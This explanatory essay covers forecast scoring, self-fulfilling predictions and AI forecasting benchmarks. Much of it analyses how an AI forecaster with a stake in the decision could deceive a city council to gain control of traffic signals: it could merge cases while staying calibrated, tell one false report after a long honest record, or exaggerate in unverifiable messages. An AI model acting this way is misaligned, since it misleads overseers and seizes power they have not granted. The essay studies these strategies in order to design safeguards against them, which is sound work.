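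### Accurate predictions that harm patients

An accurate forecast can cause harm when people act on it in the wrong way, even if the forecaster gains nothing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with good predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they are not treated. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

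Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat all of them. Seventy of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment, and 25 survive without it. Under the new policy, 15 more patients die in that period. Meanwhile, the model's score for telling survivors from non-survivors rises from 0.65 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5.

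A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% now survive. If the hospital retrains the model on its new patients, the prediction drops to 25% and the discrepancy disappears. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for choosing treatments. A model's score can also fall because its predictions led to better treatment. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the model ranks patients by risk less accurately.

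These results cover a simplified case, with a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They show how harm could arise but don't document harm to real patients. But doctors do use predictions in this way. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, help them avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. This cutoff may exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the artificial lung later improves enough to save them, nobody will find out, because none of them receives it.

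This kind of harm is hard to document for the same reason. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the prophecy is transformative if treatment would have saved him and operative if he would have died anyway. The hospital records a correct prediction either way, so its doctors can't learn from the record whether they were right to stop. The article traces the ethical problems to this failure to learn.

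As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also points to patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. This leaves the model with less data, and the treated patients may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't show.

### Advice on several actions

A council or hospital usually wants to know what would happen under each action it could take, and asking for these conditional forecasts removes part of the difficulty. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can say that the wave will come without distancing and won't come with it, and both statements stay true however officials react. For this to work in general, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action chosen. The city's traffic signals don't meet this condition if drivers speed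 up after hearing an optimistic forecast, because their speeding changes the number of deaths under the same signal plan.

Even when the condition holds, scoring the advice fails, because the council sees only the result of the action it takes. Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In the city's case, suppose that signal plan A has a 50% chance of meeting a safety target, plan B has a 25% chance, and the council takes whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the system reports honestly, the council takes plan A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the system reports 20% for plan A and the true 25% for plan B, the council takes plan B and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false report halves the chance of meeting the target, and the council can't check the 20% against an outcome because it never tries plan A.

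The system in this example steers the council towards plan B only because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. In Hudson's intensive-care example, patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Honest forecasts lead doctors to give extra care, and the system scores 0.16. A system that falsely reports a risk above 90% with extra care discourages doctors from giving it, and gets a better (lower) score of 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can make honesty a lone forecaster's best policy if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

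The decision-maker can fix this by choosing at random. Suppose the council takes the better-looking plan with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and divides each score by the probability of the plan it took. The probabilities cancel, so the expected total is the sum of the expected scores for both plans, whichever looks better. Honest forecasts give 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Reporting 20% for plan A raises its expected score to 0.34 and the total to 0.53, so the forecaster now gets a worse score by lying.

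The lottery makes the council take the worse plan one time in ten, which lowers its average chance of success by 2.5 points. The council could take the worse plan less often, but at one time in a thousand it would have to multiply the rare scores by 1,000, and the system would need a huge number of decisions to learn from them. The council must also be willing to carry out whichever plan the lottery picks. It might accept a small chance of a slower signal plan, but it can't credibly promise a small chance of one that it expects to kill people.

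Another fix is to reward the system when the council's target is met. The system then has an incentive to get the council to choose plan A, but any forecasts that rank plan A first earn the same reward, even if they are false. If the council knows that the plans differ by at least some minimum amount, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to make the worse plan attractive. This produces a correct forecast for the plan the council chooses. Rewarding results also requires the council to write down everything it values, which Hudson notes is often difficult. If the reward formula leaves out ambulance delays, the system has no incentive to account for them.

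Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the unavoidable part of the Brier score and penalising only inaccuracy. In the bank example, the honest 50% forecast would then score 0 and the extreme forecasts 0.0025, so the honest forecast would have the better score. But a single outcome isn't enough to work out how much of a bad score was unavoidable. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast, and a particular bank fails only once. The method also can't check forecasts about untried actions, although the system no longer improves its score by misreporting them.

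### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle prevents the forecast from influencing the events used to score it. A machine erases some of the oracle's answers at random before anyone reads them, and only the erased answers count towards its score. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if no forecast appears. Depositors never see an erased forecast, so the chance stays at 20% whatever the oracle answered. A forecast of 100% then has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20% (lower is better). The oracle can't predict which answers the machine will erase, so it reports 20% every time.

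Heitzig objects that this answers the wrong question, because the answer describes a world in which nobody has read it. When the regulator publishes the 20%, the bank's chance of failing becomes 23%. The gap is larger in his start-up example, where the company has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, and announcing 40% lowers it to 31%. One reply is that people often do want to know what would happen without a forecast, for instance when deciding whether a bank needs help. The regulator could also ask for a second forecast that accounts for the effect of publication, and use the difference to measure that effect. But the erased cases can't be used to test the second forecast, so the oracle's incentive to be honest doesn't extend to it.

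The design also depends on the erasure having no effect of its own. If depositors notice that the usual forecast is missing and panic, the oracle will forecast that panic. The oracle must also treat each answer separately, or it could use the answers people read to make later events more predictable. The design isn't well suited to advice either. For the city, the oracle would forecast the road deaths that would occur if the council received no recommendation, which gives little information about what a handover would do.

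### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the council chooses a plan that is easy to predict, every forecaster's accuracy improves and the differences stay the same, so no forecaster gains by steering the council towards that plan.

Suppose that the council goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan, and two forecasters both report 20% for plan A, which really has a 50% chance. The council takes plan B, and neither forecaster gains on the other. If one of them reported 50% instead, the council would take plan A, and that forecaster would beat its rival with an expected Brier score of 0.25 against 0.34. Similarly, if both exaggerate plan B's 25% chance to 80%, the council takes plan B, and a forecaster that switches to 25% beats the other. Hudson proves that honest forecasts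 are stable under this arrangement, that the council takes the best plan whenever the forecasters have settled on stable reports, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule has this property.

Hudson also trained models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let them learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's results soon stopped improving. Under competitive scoring, both measures of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

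The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which no real forecaster does. Hudson relaxed this assumption slightly by randomly switching off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts, and competition still worked. This is a milder test than one in which one forecaster knows something important about the city that the other doesn't. The scheme also gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about plans that the council rejects. The council can strengthen that reason by choosing at random only among plans it is willing to adopt, so it never has to risk a disastrous one.

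The original problem returns if an action is described vaguely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to choose without saying what she will order. A forecaster can push her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal. She can describe the options in more detail, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows slowly. The diner could search about 1,000 options in ten comparisons by halving the list each time. However, competition doesn't help if all the forecasters care about the decision itself, for instance because each would gain from the handover. They could then support the same false forecast without any of them losing to another.

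### Answers in the form of a range

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, and tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. In his proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly those that could result if readers adopted and acted on any part of it. Several sets may meet this condition, so the oracle must report the smallest, and Heitzig proves that a smallest one always exists.

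The oracle can build the set step by step. For the bank, it starts with 20%, the chance of failure if it gives no answer. Announcing 20% would raise the chance to 23%, announcing 23% would raise it to 25.7%, and so on towards 50%. If the answer must be an unbroken range, and readers never react to a range more extremely than they would to the single figures within it, the result is 20% to 50%.

This range may be too wide to use. A regulator who would step in at 30% learns little from it, and since the bank has only one self-consistent forecast, giving that single figure of 50% would be more informative. The method is more useful for the start-up, where 10% and 90% are both self-consistent. Starting from 40%, the range is 10% to 40%, which leaves out 90% even though that forecast would also come true if the oracle announced it. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that people who start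 without a forecast and keep updating would never reach 90%. He also offers another rule that includes every self-consistent forecast and gives a range of 10% to 90%.

Choosing between these rules also affects the company. Heitzig proposes that people make this choice openly and in advance, so the system has nothing left to select. The rule still needs estimates of how readers would react to each possible answer, but the oracle observes reactions only to the answers it gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question. If the system could bias those estimates, it would regain some of the control the rule is meant to remove.

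### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose a disinterested predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, that learns from a fixed set of data and gets no feedback from the consequences of its forecasts. A regulator could ask it how likely the bank is to fail if she publishes 30%, and it should output 32%. A separate program, following rules that people wrote, then decides what to publish. The predictor's training never rewarded it for making a bank fail, so a forecast of 100% has no advantage over 32%.

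When several figures are self-consistent, the separate program has to choose between them. According to Heitzig, one criterion Bengio and colleagues suggest is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, a program using this criterion would publish 10%. The complete system would still be steering events, but by a rule that outsiders can inspect and dispute.

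Before releasing an answer, the program also uses the predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. With this guardrail, a dangerous predictor would have to mislead people and also underestimate the resulting harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if the harm requires coordinated errors across many answers, if predictors that make those errors are rare to begin with, and if training doesn't reward predictors for the consequences of their forecasts. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare but haven't measured how rare. The proof also doesn't cover harm that needs little coordination, such as ruining a single bank, which might take only one false forecast and one underestimate of the harm.

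The ban on feedback is also hard to maintain outside the laboratory, because it covers the choice of future predictors as well as the training of the current one. A regulator who replaced the system because bank runs followed its forecasts would be selecting predictors by their consequences, which the design forbids.

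## What a good track record proves about a forecaster with a stake

A council that can't check an AI system's reasoning may judge it by its record. But a record of a thousand well-calibrated forecasts about the city's roads is a weaker reason to believe the next one than it may seem. A forecaster that knows nothing about roads can be just as well calibrated, and so can one that knows a great deal and reports only part of it. This is true even when publishing a forecast has no effect on the event.

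### Good calibration without knowledge

A calibration test groups past forecasts by their stated probability. For each group, the tester measures the gap between that probability and how often the predicted events happened. She then averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more forecasts.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can fail this test badly. If it rains whenever her forecast is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or more, every forecast is at least 50 points off. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who can randomize her forecasts can bring them as close to the actual frequencies as she likes, whatever the weather does, as long as it doesn't depend on that day's random choice. The weather can even depend on all her earlier forecasts.

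In one method of this kind, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally for each. Suppose it has rained three more times than it should have after her 40% forecasts, and three fewer times than it should have after her 50% forecasts. She tosses a coin to decide which of the two to announce. If it rains, either the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5, depending on the coin, so the total imbalance grows by 0.05 on average. If it stays dry, either the excess shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5, and the average growth is again 0.05.

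The weather therefore makes no difference to how fast her errors build up. If her forecasts are spaced one percentage point apart instead of ten, the errors grow by only 0.005 a day. She can always find a suitable forecast or pair of neighbouring forecasts, because it can't rain too rarely on days she forecasts 0% or too often on days she forecasts 100%. If the imbalances of two neighbouring forecasts differ in size, she chooses between them with a weighted coin.

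Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes and that rarely fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. In the proof, the test is a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster knew which probabilities her opponent was using, she would report them and pass. By the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, she can do almost as well without knowing them if she chooses her forecasts at random. Shmaya (2008) proved that a forecaster can pass without knowing the probabilities even when the record is infinite.

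Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a tester who uses a test of this kind can be nearly certain of the verdict before seeing any data. The practical threat is smaller than this suggests. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) note in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that the general proofs establish that such forecasting schemes exist without showing how to construct them. For calibration, however, the coin-tossing method is easy to carry out.

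Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities may misreport them to get a better calibration score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a way to fix one such score by calculating it from a random selection of the forecasts. This removes the incentive to misreport for a better score, but a forecaster with a stake in the decision may still misreport to influence it.

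### Calibrated forecasts that steer a decision

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and benefits from what her audience does. It illustrates the calibration test with ten days of weather. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one.

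| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truthful forecast | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Merged forecast | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Extreme forecast | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

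The truthful and merged forecasts are both perfectly calibrated. It rained on four of the five days when the truthful forecast was 80%, and on one of the five when it was 20%. It rained on three of the five days when the merged forecast was 60%, and on two of the five when it was 40%. The extreme forecasts are not calibrated, because it rained on only 80% of the days when they were 100%, and on 20% of the days when they were 0%.

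The merged forecasts contain less information. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is at least 70% would carry it on five days if they used the truthful forecasts, but never if they used the merged ones.

The merged forecasts also benefit from luck. On four of the five days with a 60% forecast, the true chance of rain was 80%, and on the fifth it was 20%. If the forecaster kept to those proportions, it would eventually rain on 68% of such days. For the 60% forecast to be accurate, she has to give it on two days with an 80% chance for every day with a 20% chance, since (80 + 80 + 20)/3 = 60.

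Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a forecaster passes a calibration test if each number she reports equals the average true chance on the occasions when she reports it. She can group different cases together and report their average chance, but she can't make them look more extreme than they are. If the true chance is always either 80% or 20%, she can't regularly report 90% and still pass.

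In the city, suppose the council decides every month whether to hand over another group of junctions, and does so if the chance of fewer crashes is at least 70%. The true chance is 90% for half of the groups and 50% for the rest. An honest system reports these chances, and the council hands over only the groups at 90%. A system that always reports 70% is also perfectly calibrated, because 70% is the average of the true chances, but the council then hands over every group.

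A council with a 70% threshold might value a successful handover at +3 and a failed one at −7, which makes it break even at 70%. Handing over a 90% group is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2 on average, and handing over a 50% group −2. With honest forecasts, the council gains an average of 1 per decision. With the merged forecast, it gains nothing on average, the same as if it refused every time.

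If the weaker groups have only a 40% chance, the overall average is 65%, and a system that always reported 70% would eventually fail the test. It could still pass by reporting 70% for all the strong groups and two-thirds of the weak ones, and 40% for the rest. Five groups in every six would then get a 70% report, and their average chance would be (3 × 90% + 2 × 40%)/5 = 70%. The council hands over those five and again gains nothing on average.

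Economists study this kind of strategy as Bayesian persuasion. In the standard model, an adviser publicly commits to a rule for turning what she learns into messages, such as the two-thirds rule above. Without this commitment, she would call every weak group strong, and a council that understood this would stop believing her. A calibration test can replace the commitment. If the system reports 70% for too many weak groups, fewer than 70% of the handovers given that forecast will succeed, and the system will fail the test.

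Jain and Perchet prove that the forecaster's best long-run result under the test is the same as what an adviser with full commitment power could achieve. They assume that the penalty for each failure exceeds what she could gain from it, so she can't do better by failing occasionally. They also assume that the overall mix of true chances stays stable over time and that the council believes every forecast from a system that is passing. A council that already knew half of the groups were weak would have reason to question a steady forecast of 70%.

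A forecaster can benefit from distorting its forecasts even if it doesn't prefer a particular decision. In Jain and Perchet's example of a financial platform, users stay longer when forecasts are vague, but precise forecasts help the platform's reputation. The true chances are 5% and 95%, and the platform's best calibrated strategy can be to report 15% and 85%. A system may not need to reason its way to such a strategy. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns, from data, the predictor that best serves the forecaster among those that pass a related calibration check.

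Calibration still offers the council some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well, in the long run, as she would by following any fixed rule that assigns an action to each forecast. In the example, the council would also have earned zero by refusing whenever the forecast was 70%. The guarantee covers only the forecasts the council received, so it doesn't measure what the council lost because the system merged the cases.

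### What the Brier score can reveal

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates correctly between 100% and 0% and one who always says 50% both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

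For the 90% and 50% groups, honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. A constant forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. The 0.04 difference measures the information the system withheld.

But the council sees only the score of 0.21, which an honest system would also get if every group really had a 70% chance. Resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones, has the same limitation. It is zero both for a system that hides the differences between groups and for an honest system when there are no differences.

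The council needs a better forecaster for comparison. If a rival honestly reported 90% and 50%, the gap of 0.04 would on average reach twice its standard error after about 68 handovers. The council might also find the pattern itself by sorting past handovers by traffic volume, or whatever else distinguishes the groups, if it has recorded that.

Foster and Hart also give a simple way to improve miscalibrated forecasts. The user replaces each forecast with the share of events given that forecast that have happened so far. If events that a system calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, she reads its 80% as 60%. But if a system forecasts 70% for every event and 70% of them happen, the method leaves its forecasts unchanged, so it can't recover the information lost by giving every event the same forecast.

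### One false report after an honest record

Merging cases requires a long series of decisions, but a system's stake may lie mainly in one of them. Suppose the system has made 999 honest forecasts when the council asks whether to give it control of every junction in the city. The true chance of success is 50%, but the system reports 95%.

Each forecast counts for a thousandth of the calibration test, so the false report can change the average gap by at most 0.001. It raises the expected Brier score over the whole record by about 0.0002, but chance alone typically moves that score by about 0.006 with the same mix of 90% and 50% cases as before.

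Even if the handover fails, the council won't learn much about whether the system lied. Failure follows an honest 95% forecast one time in twenty and this false one half the time, so it is ten times as likely if the system lied. If the council had put the chance of a lie at 1%, it should now put it at about 9%, and by then the system already controls the signals.

A system that is always honest and one that is honest only until an important decision comes up would both produce the same 999 honest forecasts, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. The record is still good evidence of ability. It would also be evidence of honesty if the earlier decisions had mattered as much to the system, or if the system couldn't tell which decisions were important.

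Concern for its reputation may keep a system honest while it still needs the council's trust. Lying benefits the system if the immediate gain exceeds the value of future trust multiplied by the chance that the lie will lose it that trust. A full handover raises the gain and may also make future trust less valuable, because the system no longer has to ask the council for anything. Jain and Perchet's main theorem doesn't cover this case, because it ranks strategies by their average payoff over an unlimited number of decisions, so no single decision affects the ranking.

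They do show how a forecaster can exploit trust over a longer period. In this version, the audience has no calibration test and learns from experience which action works best after each of two labels, "low" and "high". For the first half of the game, the forecaster says "low" when the chance of an event is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, and then she swaps the labels for the second half.

The audience judges each label by its whole history, so it is slow to notice the swap. It still treats "low" as 20% for the first eleventh of the second half. It then switches to an action suited to a chance between 25% and 50%, although the true chance is now 80%. That action earns the audience 3.8 on average, while the best one would earn 6.4. The forecaster's average payoff over the whole game rises from 2 to about 2.5. A calibration test would detect the swap, because by the end events labelled "low"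 would have happened half the time instead of 20% of the time. But the test works here only because the deception lasts so long, so it wouldn't detect a single false report.

### Messages that the council can't check

When past accuracy doesn't settle whether to believe a report, the council has to consider what the system would gain from each answer. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how much an adviser can credibly say in such messages depends on how closely her interests match the listener's.

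Suppose the best number of junctions for the AI to control is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Only the AI knows the number, and it always wants to control ten more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the number it prefers. If the council believed the AI's exact figures, the AI would add ten to each, and if the council then subtracted ten, the AI would add more.

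The AI can still credibly say whether the best number is below or above 30. The council hands over 15 junctions if it hears "below" and 65 if it hears "above", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the best number is exactly 30, the AI wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The AI prefers 15 when the best number is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the number is on.

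Using three or more different messages would not work here. If the AI wanted only one extra junction, up to seven messages would work. If it wanted 25 or more extra, its messages would carry no information. Messages from a system that wants a handover regardless of the facts would also carry no information.

These calculations assume the council knows how many extra junctions the AI wants. They also assume the AI is fully strategic, although real systems may sometimes report honestly even when lying would serve their goals.

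### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Sandroni's result covers tests that use only the forecasts a person actually makes. Olszewski and Sandroni avoid it by requiring the forecaster to state in advance what she would predict after every possible history, including those that never happen.

The test defines, for each theory, a set of outcome sequences that would lead to its rejection. Each theory assigns its own set probability zero, so a forecaster who submits the true theory passes with probability one. The sets also overlap so that, however an ignorant forecaster chooses her theory at random, some sequences are certain to make her fail.

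Olszewski and Sandroni are cautious about how useful this is, and don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. For any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant forecaster can still make failure very unlikely under all of them. The basic test also needs an infinite record. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, but it may occasionally reject the true one.

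Tests are easier to design when everyone agrees on some facts about the process. In an example from Sandroni and Shmaya, every outcome is an independent toss of the same biased coin. The tester can require the forecaster to announce one probability at the start, repeat it every day and match the long-run frequency. Someone who doesn't know the bias can't reliably pass.

Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test for a broader class of processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Their test works with an infinite record, but they prove that no test based only on forecasts and outcomes can work for this class with a finite record. A council would have only a finite record and would rarely know that road crashes follow such a simple pattern. These tests are also designed to detect ignorance, and none of the proofs shows that they would detect an informed system that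 merges cases.

### Comparing rival forecasters

Competition can improve a forecaster's incentives, and it also gives the council evidence from past forecasts. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to the events that happened. If the first forecaster gave the whole record of events probability f and the second gave it probability g, the first gets a rating of f/(f + g).

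In the city example, suppose a rival correctly reports 90% and 50% while the system always reports 70%. A successful handover in a strong group multiplies the ratio of f to g by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which favours the rival. A failure there multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, which favours the system. Over many handovers in both kinds of group, the ratio typically grows by about 11% per handover and reaches 100 to 1 after about 45 handovers.

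A forecaster can win the comparison and still be wrong. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, the true chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The test comes to favour the 60% forecaster.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which suits the merging problem well. The tester checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. The system's 70% looks accurate overall, but 90% of handovers succeed when the rival forecasts 90%, and 50% succeed when the rival forecasts 50%. The system's 70% is therefore wrong in both groups, while the rival's forecasts are correct. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do.

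Comparing a forecaster with a rival helps only if the rival distinguishes cases that the forecaster lumps together, and two copies of one AI system may lump together the same cases. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites a proof that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even with an infinite record.

### Contracts that ignorant forecasters refuse

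The council can offer terms that only a knowledgeable forecaster would accept, instead of testing her after she has given advice. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each expert according to how much better her Brier score is than her rival's, plus a small fixed bonus. An expert who knows the true probability expects to earn at least the bonus, whatever her rival says.

Suppose an uninformed expert knows only that the chance is either 50% or 90%. Her safest forecast is 70%, which is 20 points off either way. If her rival knows the truth, she expects to lose 0.2² = 0.04. She will therefore refuse a contract with a bonus of 0.02 if she judges it by its worst case. To make her refuse, the bonus must be less than 0.04, which is a quarter of the squared distance between the two probabilities she considers possible. The published proof uses half of that squared distance, which is 0.08 in this example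 and would lead her to accept.

The contract can work even with a single outcome, but only if the uninformed expert believes that her rival may know the truth. Two uninformed experts who agree to give identical forecasts would both collect the bonus.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, examine a single adviser. They show that if experts are people who already know the probabilities, any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to every charlatan. A contract can screen out charlatans if experts are instead people who know how to find out more. Under the contract they propose, the adviser receives a fixed sum, names the outcome she thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

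In their example, one of two possible outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study correctly identifies the likelier outcome three times in four. A charlatan who thinks the two are equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, while an expert who runs the study has a 37.5% chance. If the payment is 36 and the penalty is 80, the charlatan expects to lose 4 and the expert expects to gain 6 before paying for the study. The contract works if the study costs no more than 6.

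A charlatan who feels sure enough about one outcome would still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan while remaining acceptable to every expert. This contract, like Barreras and Riascos's, also assumes that the adviser cares only about the payments. A system that wants control of the signals might accept an expected loss of 4 for a chance to influence the vote.

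### Payments that cancel the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an adviser who has a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may benefit if the mayor rents it. Boutilier proposes paying her by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. The choice of venue then doesn't affect her total reward, so she does best by reporting her real belief.

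Suppose that an AI system values a handover at 0.2 Brier points, and that the true chance of success is 50%. If the system honestly reports 50%, the council refuses the handover and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it reports 70%, the expected penalty rises to 0.29, but the council agrees, and the value of the handover reduces the net penalty to 0.09. If the council adds 0.2 to the penalty whenever it agrees to a handover, the net penalty for the false report is 0.29, so the system does better by reporting honestly.

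The council must know what the handover is worth to the system. If the council subtracts only 0.1, the false report has a net penalty of 0.19, which is still better for the system than reporting honestly. The system would then exaggerate any true chance between about 38% and 70%. Boutilier proves that if the decision-maker knows each of the expert's values to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting.

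The council can reduce the remaining distortion by giving accuracy more weight. If it multiplies the Brier score by 100 and still subtracts 0.1 too little, the system gains by exaggerating only when the true chance is above about 67%. A mistaken handover then does the council little harm, because it is almost indifferent between its options. Boutilier also considers keeping the decision threshold secret, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, since the expert can still guess where the threshold is.

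Boutilier's model assumes that the decision-maker sees the outcome whatever she decides. The mayor will find out whether it rained even if she rents the hall, but a council that rejects a handover won't find out how it would have gone. An expert may also refuse to take part unless she is paid at least as much as she hopes to gain by staying silent. But an employer can require an employee to give a forecast, and a developer can require one from an AI system.

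The mayor might discover how much the owner of the hall pays the forecaster. It is harder to find out what an AI system values. Its developer knows which reward it used in training, but the trained system may have come to value something else. The developer can't set a payment to cancel the system's stake without knowing how large that stake is.

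## How accurate AI forecasts have been in tournaments and benchmarks

Forecasting competitions can at least show how often an AI system is right when it has nothing to gain by misreporting. In each of three public competitions in 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as skilled people, or slightly better, on questions with clear answers that arrived within months. There is much less evidence on questions like the council's, about what an action would do over several years.

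### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a constantly updated set of questions about future events. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the Forecasting Research Institute takes "market" questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and generates "dataset" questions from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. A market question might ask whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. They answered a single set of questions in July 2024.

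*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as of autumn 2026. Each score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. The last two columns of the table give the approximate Brier score for each, and the forecasts that a calibrated forecaster with that score would make if she were equally confident every time.

| Forecaster | Score | Brier score | Equivalent forecasts |
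|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 100% or 0% |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 | 89% or 11% |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 | 89% or 11% |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 | 83% or 17% |
| Language models without special tuning | about 61 | 0.152 | 81% or 19% |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 | 50% |

Harford points out that ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to guessing than to perfection. But the scale makes forecasters look worse than they are, because it takes the square root of the error. Someone whose 89% forecasts come true 89% of the time is doing well, even though nobody can get a perfect score of 100 on truly uncertain events.

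The superforecasters and the latest AI systems haven't answered any of the same questions, so comparing them depends on the adjustment for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published code and data, explains this adjustment for market questions. On the 57 settled market questions from 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market prices had a score of 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. The market's average score across all the benchmark's market questions is 0.0769. Subtracting 0.0173 from that gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the 100-point scale. The best AI system, from a company called Cassi, beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered and scored 76.6.

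This method assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on every question, but Dominus found that the average entrant did better against the market when the price was near 50%. Correcting for this only changed the superforecasters' result from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The small sample matters more. With only 57 questions, the superforecasters' true advantage over the market could plausibly be anything from 0.002 to 0.035, so a gap of 0.005 between them and Cassi means very little.

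Scores from different dates also aren't comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported market scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI. By August, the same human forecasts scored 75.6, only because newer questions had raised the average difficulty.

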